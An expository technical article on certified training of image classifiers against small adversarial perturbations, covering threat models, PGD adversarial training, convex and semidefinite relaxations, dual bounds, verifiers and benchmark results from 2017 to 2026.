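# Training neural networks to be provably robust with convex relaxations, 2017–2026

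## What it means to prove that a classifier resists small perturbations

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a computer can afterwards prove that no change to a given image, up to a stated size, will change the network's answer. Testing cannot establish this, because a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The methods discussed here, which began in 2017, all train the network against an estimate of its worst case that is guaranteed never to be too optimistic.

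Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported that networks misclassify these inputs, called adversarial examples, with high confidence. They attributed the errors to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which lets many tiny changes, one per pixel, add up to a large change in the output.

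### The perturbation, the network and the margin

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do, which security researchers call a threat model. In this one, the attacker may change every pixel value of an image x by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The permitted images form the ℓ∞ ball around x:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

Despite its name, this ball is a box with one dimension for each pixel value. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can change by up to two brightness steps in either direction, the box holds up to 5³⁰⁷² distinct images, a number with more than 2,000 digits, which is too many to check one by one. The box also only roughly matches the set of images that look the same to a person. For example, a proof about the box does not cover a rotated image or one with a sticker on it.

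The classifiers are ReLU networks, which alternate linear maps with the function ReLU(v) = max(v, 0). The last layer gives each class a score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the true class minus the score of a rival. If the lowest margin anywhere in the box is positive for every rival, the classifier is robust at that image. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) use this in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* to reduce verification to finding the sign of a global minimum. If the minimum is negative, the input where it occurs is misclassified.

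A network with two inputs, two ReLUs and a single rival class is small enough to check by hand. Let its margin be

z = 3.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

The unperturbed input is (0, 0), where the margin is 3.5, and the radius is 1. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can be anything from −2 to 2, so either ReLU may be on (positive input) or off. Neurons of this sort, whose state the box leaves open, are unstable. Two unstable neurons make four cases:

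- Both off: z = 3.5 throughout.
- Only the first on: z = 3.5 − (x1 + x2). The sum is at most 2, so z is at least 1.5.
- Only the second on: z = 3.5 − (x1 − x2), and again z is at least 1.5.
- Both on: the x2 terms cancel and z = 3.5 − 2·x1, which falls to 1.5 when x1 = 1.

The true minimum margin is therefore 1.5, attained along the whole edge x1 = 1. Since this is positive, the network is robust on this box. The argument was easy because the margin is linear within each case, but the number of cases can double with every additional unstable neuron.

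### Attacks, and training on them

Training normally adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this procedure and arrived at a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

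Here y is the true label. The inner maximum is the robust loss, the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause. Finding it means attacking the network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand that attack. Nobody knows how to compute the robust loss exactly and fast enough to be useful, so every practical method uses a substitute.

Mądry and colleagues replaced it with the result of an attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the box and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any value that has left the box back to the boundary, and repeats:

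x′ ← project onto B(x, ε) [ x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) ]

PGD always ends on a permitted perturbation, so the loss there cannot exceed the worst-case loss. Any attack therefore gives a lower bound on the robust loss. Adversarial training trains the network on the perturbed images that such an attack finds.

Mądry and colleagues tested how good the lower bound is by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that the experiment could not exclude isolated points with a much higher loss.

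The two-ReLU network shows how an attack can miss the smallest margin. If PGD starts at (−0.8, 0.1), where both ReLUs are off, the margin is flat and the gradient is zero, so the attack never moves. It returns a margin of 3.5, when the true minimum is 1.5. A quarter of the square is flat like this. From the rest of the square, PGD reaches 1.5 given enough steps, so a few random restarts solve the problem here, but in a network with thousands of neurons nobody knows where the flat regions are.

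### Why broken defences led to a demand for proofs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The inventors of these defences argued, without proofs, that they would hold against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or vanishingly small. Attacks like PGD therefore failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

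The attacks were often simple to repair. Some defences passed the image through a filter with no usable derivative before feeding it to the network. Athalye and colleagues ran the filter as usual in the forward pass, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when they computed the gradient. With this and related techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. They did not defeat adversarial training, and the network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at a radius of about 8/255.

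The episode shows that the published evaluations could not distinguish defences that worked from those that didn't. It does not show that every defence without a proof is worthless, and adversarial training has held up rather well since. But a defence fails if even one attack works, so a defender has to rule out every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet.

### Bounds from the other side

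Proving that no attack can succeed requires an upper bound on the robust loss. This bound usually comes from a convex relaxation, which is a convex set containing every value the network can reach from the box, and usually others. Optimising over this set is easier than optimising over the reachable values alone. The lowest margin in the set is at most the true minimum, so if it is positive, the classifier is robust.

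De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out how a bound on the margin becomes a bound on the loss. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, depends only on the differences between scores, and it rises when a rival's score rises. Putting the lower bounds on the margins in place of the real margins therefore gives a loss at least as high as any attack could cause. The robust loss sits between two quantities that a computer can calculate:

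loss at the attacked image ≤ robust loss ≤ loss computed from the relaxation's margins

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand quantity, while certified training in its original form minimises the right-hand one. The relaxation can use either linear inequalities or interval bounds, which take less computation and give each neuron only a lowest and a highest value.

Attacks can underestimate the worst-case loss, and relaxations can overestimate it. With two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−z)), so the robust loss of the two-ReLU network is about 0.20. The stuck attack gives 0.03, which makes the network look safer than it is. A loose relaxation that could establish only z ≥ −1 would give 1.31 and fail to prove that the network is robust, even though it is. A relaxation's tightness is how close it comes to the true worst case.

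### Verifiers, exact and otherwise

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a classifier is robust at a given image. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the two standard definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is sound if the classifier is robust whenever the verifier returns "robust", and complete if it returns "robust" whenever the classifier is robust. A relaxation used by itself is sound but incomplete. An attack whose failure is taken to mean "robust" is complete but unsound, because it never rejects a robust image but may well accept a fragile one.

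Verification that is both sound and complete can take a lot of computation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Splitting on the state of each of n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ subproblems. Their solver avoided most of the splits and proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which was large at the time.

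Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, later found gaps in the NP-completeness proof and repaired them. They ask whether any input from a specified set leads to an output in another specified set, which covers the search for an adversarial example. The problem remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Part of their repair shows that fixing which ReLUs are on and which are off leaves only a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from ReLUs whose state is undecided, and training can influence how many of those there are.

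Branch and bound uses the same fact. In the version of Bunel and colleagues, the verifier first uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the proof is done. If the verifier finds an actual input with a negative margin, the classifier is not robust and the search also ends. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem, either by cutting the box in two or, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes, by treating one unstable ReLU separately as on and as off. It then bounds each part, usually more tightly because the relaxation has less to cover, discards the parts with positive bounds, and splits the others again. When a part has no unstable ReLUs left, the margin there is linear and a linear program finds its exact minimum, as in the four cases above, but a good relaxation lets the verifier stop long before that.

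Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the leading verifiers, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, still combine branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. But every run has a time limit, and a complete method that runs out of time proves nothing. On six networks that had undergone certified training, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 checks undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Adversarially trained networks are much harder to verify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, tried the first ten images on each of their adversarially trained networks, using another verifier with the same time limit per image, and could not certify any.

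Strictly, a certificate applies only to an idealised network that computes with real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that such rounding triggers, and every verifier they tested missed it. They designed these networks to be malicious, so the result gives little indication of how often rounding would invalidate an ordinary certificate.

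### Three accuracies and five standard tests

Researchers summarise a classifier with three percentages, all measured on test images. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within ε causes an error. The share of images on which the network is actually robust lies between the last two, which can be far apart. One network that Mao and colleagues trained adversarially has a standard accuracy of 88.67% on CIFAR-10 and an empirical robust accuracy of 72.41% at ε = 2/255, but its certified accuracy is roughly zero.

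Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier is allowed to run. The 2026 competition included two networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one wider than the other. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, 66.04% against 60.28%, but the verifier timed out on 6.58% of the images for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider one. If all of those images were robust, the totals would be 72.62% and 74.61%, putting the wider network ahead, so it is not yet known which network is more robust.

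Most papers report results on some or all of five combinations of dataset and radius. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in many more categories. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one brightness step. The accuracies below come from Mao and colleagues and are for CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that researchers have used to compare most certified training methods since 2021.

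| Dataset | Image size | Classes | ε | Standard accuracy, normal training | Empirical robust accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.97% |
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 0.3 | 99.50% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 35.93% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 1/255 | 47.96% | 33.16% |

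How hard a given radius is depends on the dataset. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 allows changes of 76 brightness steps, but the task is still fairly easy because most pixels in a scanned digit are close to pure black or pure white. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of that radius makes the problem very hard. On TinyImageNet, this architecture classifies only about 48% of unperturbed images correctly even with normal training, so certified accuracy there should be judged against that ceiling.

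## The first trainable proofs: linear relaxation and its dual, 2017–2018

Training can use a relaxation only if it is fast to compute, because the bound must be recomputed after every weight update. In late 2017 two groups independently found relaxations that were fast enough. The method in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) uses linear inequalities and works for networks of any depth. The method in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix, and works only for networks with one hidden layer.

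### From the reachable outputs to a linear program

Suppose that someone could run every image in the box B(x, ε) through the network f and collect the resulting vectors of class scores. They would form the set that Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope:

Z(x) = { f(x′) : x′ in B(x, ε) }

With hidden layers, this set is generally not convex. Exact verifiers have to find the lowest margin in it, which is hard. Wong and Kolter instead enclose the set in a larger convex set.

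To build the larger set, write h₁ = x for the image. Each layer computes pᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢhᵢ + bᵢ, where Wᵢ holds the weights and bᵢ the constant terms (biases). The ReLUs then give hᵢ₊₁ = max(pᵢ₊₁, 0), except that the last vector, pₖ, holds the class scores themselves. The linear steps need no approximation. For a ReLU, suppose that its input p always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and h = p. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. Both are linear too, so only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation. Its graph is a bent line, and Wong and Kolter replace it with three inequalities:

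- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ p
- h ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l)

Together they describe a triangle whose upper edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and whose lower edges are the graph of the ReLU. This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph between l and u. Its area is |l|·u/2, so the relaxation is tight when either bound is close to zero and loose when the input can range far on both sides of zero.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used the triangle's inequalities inside an exact solver to rule out large groups of on/off combinations without examining each one. Wong and Kolter dropped the search over combinations and kept only the relaxation.

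Finding the lowest margin in the relaxed set is a linear program:

minimise z = c·pₖ, subject to the box, the layer equations and the three inequalities for every unstable neuron

Here c is +1 for the true class, −1 for one rival and 0 elsewhere, so a ten-class problem needs nine programs per image.

In the two-ReLU network with margin z = 3.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), both inputs range from −2 to 2, so the upper edge of each triangle is h ≤ p/2 + 1. Call the two relaxed outputs r1 and r2. Then

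r1 + r2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

and the margin is at least 0.5. The relaxed set does contain a point with this margin. At x = (1, 0) it allows both outputs to be 1.5, although the real ReLUs there output 1. The linear program therefore returns 0.5 where the true minimum is 1.5. That is loose, but still enough for a proof.

Linear programs are easier to solve than exact verification problems, but this one has variables for every neuron in the network. Solving nine of them for every training image at every step would take far too long.

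### The dual as a modified backward pass

The calculation above needed no solver because it only added two of the inequalities and checked their sum over the box. Every linear program has a dual, the companion problem of finding the best lower bound of this kind. A feasible dual solution assigns weights to the constraints so that their weighted sum gives a lower bound on the margin. The best dual solution gives exactly the minimum of the original program.

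Any feasible dual solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin, even if it is far from optimal. If that bound is positive, the classifier is robust, regardless of how the dual variables were chosen. By contrast, if a solver stops early on the primal problem, the value it returns does not prove robustness, because other points in the relaxed set may have lower margins.

Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through the network produces a feasible dual solution. The pass carries coefficients from the margin back towards the pixels:

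νₖ = −c

ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀ νᵢ₊₁, for i = k − 1 down to 1

Between ν̂ᵢ and νᵢ, each neuron changes its own coefficient according to its state:

| State of the neuron | Coefficient ν |
|---|---|
| Always off | 0 |
| Always on | ν̂ |
| Unstable, ν̂ ≥ 0 | ν̂ · u/(u − l) |
| Unstable, ν̂ < 0 | ν̂ · α, for any α from 0 to 1 |

Apart from the sign, ν̂ᵢ holds the coefficients of layer i's ReLU outputs in a linear lower bound on the margin, and νᵢ holds the coefficients of the ReLU inputs. If ν̂ is positive, the margin falls as the ReLU's output rises, so the proof needs an upper bound on that output. This bound is the upper edge of the triangle, which has slope u/(u − l). If ν̂ is negative, the proof needs a lower bound. Any line αp with α from 0 to 1 is valid because it never rises above the ReLU, and the two extremes give h ≥ 0 and h ≥ p.

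This is almost the same computation as backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in training. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by 1 at each ReLU that is on and by 0 at each ReLU that is off. The computation here also multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1 at each unstable neuron.

At the end of the pass, the lower bound on the margin is

J = − Σ bᵢ·νᵢ₊₁ − x·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ l·max(ν, 0)

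where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons. The terms with b and x give the value of the linear bound at the unperturbed image. ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the pixel coefficients, and ε times this sum is the most that a permitted perturbation can take off. The last term is the cost of the relaxation. It is never positive, because l is negative for an unstable neuron, and it disappears if no neuron is unstable.

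For the two-ReLU network, the margin is the only output, so c = 1 and the pass starts with ν₃ = −1:

1. Both ReLU outputs enter the margin with weight −1, so ν̂₂ = (1, 1).
2. Both neurons are unstable with l = −2 and u = 2. The factor u/(u − l) is 1/2, so ν₂ = (1/2, 1/2).
3. Going back through the first layer gives ν̂₁ = (1/2 + 1/2, 1/2 − 1/2) = (1, 0). The coefficients of x2 cancel.
4. The bias contributes 3.5, the perturbation takes off 1 × (1 + 0) = 1, and each unstable neuron takes off 2 × 1/2 = 1.

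The bound is 3.5 − 1 − 2 = 0.5, the same as the minimum of the linear program.

In this example α never appears, because both entries of ν̂₂ are positive. If the margin were 3.5 + ReLU(x1 + x2) instead, ν̂₂ would be −1 and the bound would be 3.5 − 2α. The best choice is α = 0, which gives the true minimum of 3.5. Wong and Kolter fix α = u/(u − l) for every unstable neuron instead of searching for the best value. Here that makes α = 1/2 and gives a bound of 2.5, which is valid but loose. With this fixed choice, an unstable neuron multiplies its coefficient by the same factor whether the coefficient is positive or negative, so the backward pass becomes a chain of matrix products that can process many objectives at once.

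### Finding the activation bounds

The triangles depend on l and u, which we have so far taken as given. In the first hidden layer, they are easy to compute exactly. Each neuron's input is a linear function of the pixels, so its bounds are its value at the unperturbed image plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For both neurons in the example, this is 0 ± 1 × (1 + 1), which gives the −2 and 2 used earlier.

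Wong and Kolter use the dual again to bound neurons in deeper layers, treating each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network. One backward pass gives a lower bound on the neuron's value, and a pass with the sign of c reversed gives an upper bound. The bounds for one layer determine that layer's triangles, which are then used to compute the bounds for the next layer. Ehlers had instead computed initial bounds with interval arithmetic, which passes a lowest and a highest value through each layer, and then tightened them by solving two linear programs per neuron.

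Wong and Kolter also tried interval arithmetic alone, which takes less computation. On a small random network with four hidden layers, the true range of one output over the box was 1.81 to 1.85. The dual bounds were close to this, but the interval bounds ran from −11.68 to 13.47. They concluded that such bounds were of little use for robust classification. That is a fair conclusion for a random network, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a network is trained against the interval bounds from the start.

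The dual bounds take a lot of computation because Wong and Kolter have to pass one vector through the network for every input dimension, which is 784 for an MNIST image, and another for every unstable neuron. They described this as the part of their method that scales worst and suggested random projections, which they later adopted, as one possible remedy.

### Training on the bound

Wong and Kolter trained on the cross-entropy with J in place of each margin. They proved that this substitution gives an upper bound on the robust loss for any monotonic loss that does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. The calculation consists of matrix products, absolute values, maxima and the ratios u/(u − l), so standard software can differentiate it, including the steps that produce l and u. An ordinary gradient method can then minimise the bound without a linear programming solver.

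The gradient can lower this loss in several ways. It can raise the margin at the unperturbed image. It can also shrink ‖ν̂₁‖₁, and the effect is visible in the trained MNIST network, whose convolutional filters are mostly zeros, with some zero throughout. Or it can tighten the relaxation by making more neurons stable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reported how many ReLUs could not be shown to be stable at ε = 0.1. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network had about 121 of 4,804 on average, compared with about 546 in an adversarially trained network of the same design.

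Training changes the network so that the bound fits it better. Wong and Kolter compared the dual bound with the exact minimum of the linear program and found the two very close for the robustly trained network, much closer than for random or normally trained ones. The comparison measures only the looseness from fixing α, not the gap between the linear program's minimum and the true margin.

They first tried the method on a toy problem with 12 randomly labelled points in a square. After normal training, the boxes of radius 0.08 around some points contained regions that the network classified differently from the point itself. Certified training produced a boundary that provably avoided all 12 boxes. On MNIST, the optimisation sometimes stalled, depending on the random starting weights. Every stalled run they observed succeeded when they started with a radius of ε = 0.05 and raised it to 0.1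 over the first half of training.

The certificate is also useful when the true label is unknown. If the bound is positive for the predicted class, every image within ε of the input gets the same prediction. An adversarial example within ε of a correctly classified image cannot pass this check, because the original image gets a different prediction. A defender who flags every input that fails will therefore catch all such adversarial examples, but will also flag some harmless inputs.

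### Results on small networks

Papers from this period report errors instead of accuracies. Clean error is 100% minus standard accuracy, PGD error is 100% minus empirical robust accuracy under the PGD attack, and guaranteed error is 100% minus certified accuracy. Wong and Kolter tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes), HAR (smartphone sensor readings labelled with the wearer's activity) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

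| Dataset | ε | Clean error, normal training | Clean error, certified training | PGD error, certified training | Guaranteed error, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

For the normally trained networks, the same bound gave no guarantee on the three image datasets, and PGD raised their errors to more than 80%. The SVHN figures are slightly uncertain because the paper gives the guaranteed error as 42.09% in its text and 40.67% in its table.

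The method worked best on MNIST, where no attack within the radius, known or unknown, could push the error above 5.82%, and the clean error rose by less than one percentage point. On Fashion-MNIST the clean error more than doubled, and on SVHN the guaranteed error was about 40% at a radius of only two and a half brightness steps.

The networks were also small. Wong and Kolter used two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers for the image datasets, and a single hidden layer of 500 neurons for HAR. Training on MNIST took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as normal training.

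A guaranteed error is only an upper limit on the worst-case error, which is known exactly for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network. Tjeng and colleagues wrote the exact problem as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU has a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. They solved the problem for every test image, taking 3.5 seconds per image on average, and found that an attack within the radius exists for 4.38% of images. PGD had found attacks for 4.11%. The relaxation therefore failed to certify 1.44% of the images even though the network was robust on them.

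The gap between the guaranteed error and the true worst-case error grew at larger radii. For a network of the same design trained with the same relaxation at ε = 0.3, the guaranteed error was 35.03% and the true worst-case error was 25.79%. The clean error also rose to 11.40%, so the looser bound was only part of the problem.

A further experiment on HAR shows that a bound can be tight even when the classifier is bad. Wong and Kolter trained the one-layer network at increasing radii, and the guaranteed error stayed within one percentage point of the error under a one-step gradient attack. But the clean error was already 47.66% at ε = 0.25. At ε = 1, the clean error, the error under attack and the guaranteed error were all 81.80%, which is what happens when a network gives every input the same answer, and such a network is easy to verify. Training thus tightens the bound partly by simplifying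 the network, which can reduce accuracy.

### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues started from the gradient of the margin. For a linear classifier, the largest drop in the margin is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. A network's gradient changes from place to place, so its value at the unperturbed image guarantees nothing, but its largest value anywhere in the box does:

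z(x′) ≥ z(x) − ε · max over the box of ‖∇z‖₁

With one hidden layer of m neurons, the gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s. W holds the first layer's weights, v the weights with which the neurons enter the margin, and s has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Raghunathan and colleagues let each entry of s take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some image in the box produces that combination. Since ‖g‖₁ is the maximum of t·g over all vectors t with entries between −1 and 1, the problem becomes

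maximise tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s, over s in [0, 1]ᵐ and t in [−1, 1]ᵈ

where d is the number of pixel values. The unknowns multiply each other, so the problem is not convex. It closely resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them, and the relaxation follows the one that Goemans and Williamson devised for MAXCUT in 1995.

The first step is to rescale s to run from −1 to 1 and stack 1, t and s into a vector y. Every product of two unknowns is then an entry of the matrix P = yyᵀ, and the objective is linear in these entries. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, its diagonal entries are at most 1, and it has rank one because it comes from a single vector. Dropping the rank condition leaves a convex problem, a semidefinite program, whose maximum is at least as high as the original problem's.

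In the two-ReLU network, the looseness comes from dropping the rank condition. With the condition in place, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, |s1 + s2| + |s1 − s2|, is at most 2, which gives a margin of 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, the true minimum. Dropping the condition raises the bound on the sum to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and lowers the certified margin to about 1.09. This is still better than the 0.5 from the triangle relaxation, but the triangle relaxation is tighter on some other networks. If every neuron is stable on the box, the triangle relaxation is exact, while the semidefinite program still allows each neuron to switch because it contains no information about the image.

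For the same reason, one semidefinite program per pair of classes covers the entire test set. There are 45 pairs of digits, and each program took about ten minutes. That is acceptable once but not at every training step, so Raghunathan and colleagues turned to the dual, as Wong and Kolter had. Up to a constant factor, it bounds the semidefinite maximum by

D · λ⁺(M − diag(q)) + Σ max(q, 0)

M is a matrix built from the weights, D is its size, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all are negative. Every vector q gives a valid bound, so training can adjust q together with the weights. Each step needs only the leading eigenvectors of a few matrices. The certificates from this training were nearly as good as those from solving the semidefinite programs in full.

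Their network had 500 hidden neurons. On MNIST at ε = 0.1 it reached a clean error of 4.2% and a guaranteed error of 35%, against 5.8% for Wong and Kolter. Most of this difference comes from the networks. Wong and Kolter could train a deeper, convolutional one, which the semidefinite method did not cover. For a fairer comparison they also trained a network with the same single hidden layer, and Raghunathan and colleagues applied both bounds to both networks:

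| Training | PGD error | Guaranteed error, semidefinite bound | Guaranteed error, linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| On the linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

With equal architectures the gap shrinks to 35% against 26%, and the network with the worse guarantee resists PGD better. More surprisingly, each bound is almost useless on the network trained against the other. Both networks are fairly robust in practice, so a certifiable network needs both robustness and a structure that the particular bound can exploit. The number of unstable neurons probably explains the 99%. Tjeng and colleagues were unable to prove stability for about 298 of the 500 neurons in the semidefinite network, and each of these adds a triangle to the linear relaxation. Their exact method also ran out of time on many images for this network. It placed the true worst-case error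 between 14.36% and 30.81%, so the 35% was at least four percentage points too high and possibly twenty.

Later in 2018, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) removed the same group's earlier restriction to one hidden layer. It proposed a tighter semidefinite relaxation for arbitrary ReLU networks and obtained meaningful guarantees on three networks that had not been trained against that relaxation. This made it a better tool for verification than the 2017 methods, whose guarantees depended on training.

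### Multipliers from a second network

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) derived the dual differently in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. They kept the exact equation for each layer instead of relaxing the ReLUs first, but allowed violations and added a term to the objective that multiplies each violation by a number, its Lagrange multiplier. A real run of the network violates none of the equations, so these terms are zero for it, and the optimum of the loosened problem is a valid bound for any multipliers. The loosened problem splits into a small problem for each neuron, which is easy to solve for ReLUs and for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Finding the best multipliers is an unconstrained convex problem, and a verifier can stop at any moment and still have a valid bound. For ReLU networks, the best bound equals that of the triangle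 program. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applies to a broad class of methods that relax neurons one at a time.

This first method only verified networks that were already trained, because optimising the multipliers for every image was too slow to do during training. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) used a second network to predict the multipliers from the classifier's activations and the true label. Both networks train together to lower the bound. Bad multipliers loosen the bound but don't invalidate it, so the proof holds even though the second network's outputs are approximate.

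On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the method cut the guaranteed error to 4.44% and the clean error to 1.20%. Wong and Kolter's method had needed five hours of training. On a slightly faster graphics processor, this one matched their result in six minutes and reached its own best in 20. On SVHN, the guaranteed error fell from 40.67% to 37.56%. The group also believed it was the first to report a non-trivial guarantee on CIFAR-10 for a network trained to be verifiable. At a radius of 0.03, close to 8/255, the guaranteed error was 73.33% and the clean error 51.36%.

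As a baseline, Dvijotham and colleagues replaced the second network with one that always outputs zeros. Setting all multipliers to zero reduces the bound to plain interval arithmetic, which Wong and Kolter had dismissed after testing it on a random network. On SVHN, its guaranteed error of 45.92% was clearly worse than that of the learned multipliers. But on MNIST the baseline reached 5.00%, below the 5.82% that Wong and Kolter had obtained with a much tighter relaxation, and on CIFAR-10 it came within 1.5 percentage points of the learned multipliers. The MNIST comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound, because the training procedures also differed in other ways. In particular, Dvijotham and colleagues always raised the radius gradually from zero.

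## Reaching larger networks and CIFAR-10, 2018

The networks that Wong and Kolter certified had a few thousand hidden neurons. Their method was impractical for much larger networks because the computation needed for its bound can grow with the square of the number of neurons. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) made the computation needed for training grow only in proportion to network size, and trained a network with 107,496 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10.

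### Why the exact bound did not scale

Wong and Kolter bound every hidden neuron by sending one vector through the network for each pixel value and another for each unstable neuron. A wider network needs more vectors, and each vector takes longer to process, so doubling the width can quadruple the time and memory.

The absolute values in the bound prevent the vectors from being merged into one. A single vector passed through the network would be enough to compute the terms that contain the biases, because those terms are sums of products. But the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the pixel coefficients, so each coefficient has to be computed separately first.

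In a CIFAR-10 network whose first layer has 32,768 neurons, passing the 3,072 pixel vectors through that layer produces a table of about 100 million entries. In single precision, the table takes 400 megabytes for one image, or 20 gigabytes for a batch of 50, not counting any vectors for unstable neurons. When Wong and colleagues timed a single convolutional layer, the exact computation ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units.

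### Estimating the sums with random vectors

Their remedy relies on a property of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean. If C₁ and C₂ are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then 3C₁ − 4C₂ has the same distribution as 7C, where C is another standard Cauchy number and 7 = |3| + |−4|. The median of |C| is 1, so the median of |3C₁ − 4C₂| is 7. In general,

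‖a‖₁ ≈ median over k = 1, …, r of | Σ aⱼ·Cⱼₖ |

With normally distributed numbers, the same trick would measure the Euclidean length, which is 5 here. Wong and colleagues use this version for perturbations bounded in Euclidean distance.

They send r vectors through the network, each a random mixture of all the pixel values, instead of one vector per pixel value. This works because the fixed choice of α makes this pass linear, so a random mixture of inputs produces the same mixture of coefficients. Since max(ν, 0) = (|ν| + ν)/2, the relaxation term Σ l·max(ν, 0) splits into a sum of absolute values, which they estimate in the same way, and an ordinary sum, which needs one vector.

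Most of their experiments use r = 50. An estimate from 50 vectors is typically off by about a fifth, and it can be too low, in which case it is not a valid bound. They therefore use the estimates only for training and compute the exact bound when they certify test images. This is feasible because certification stores nothing for a gradient.

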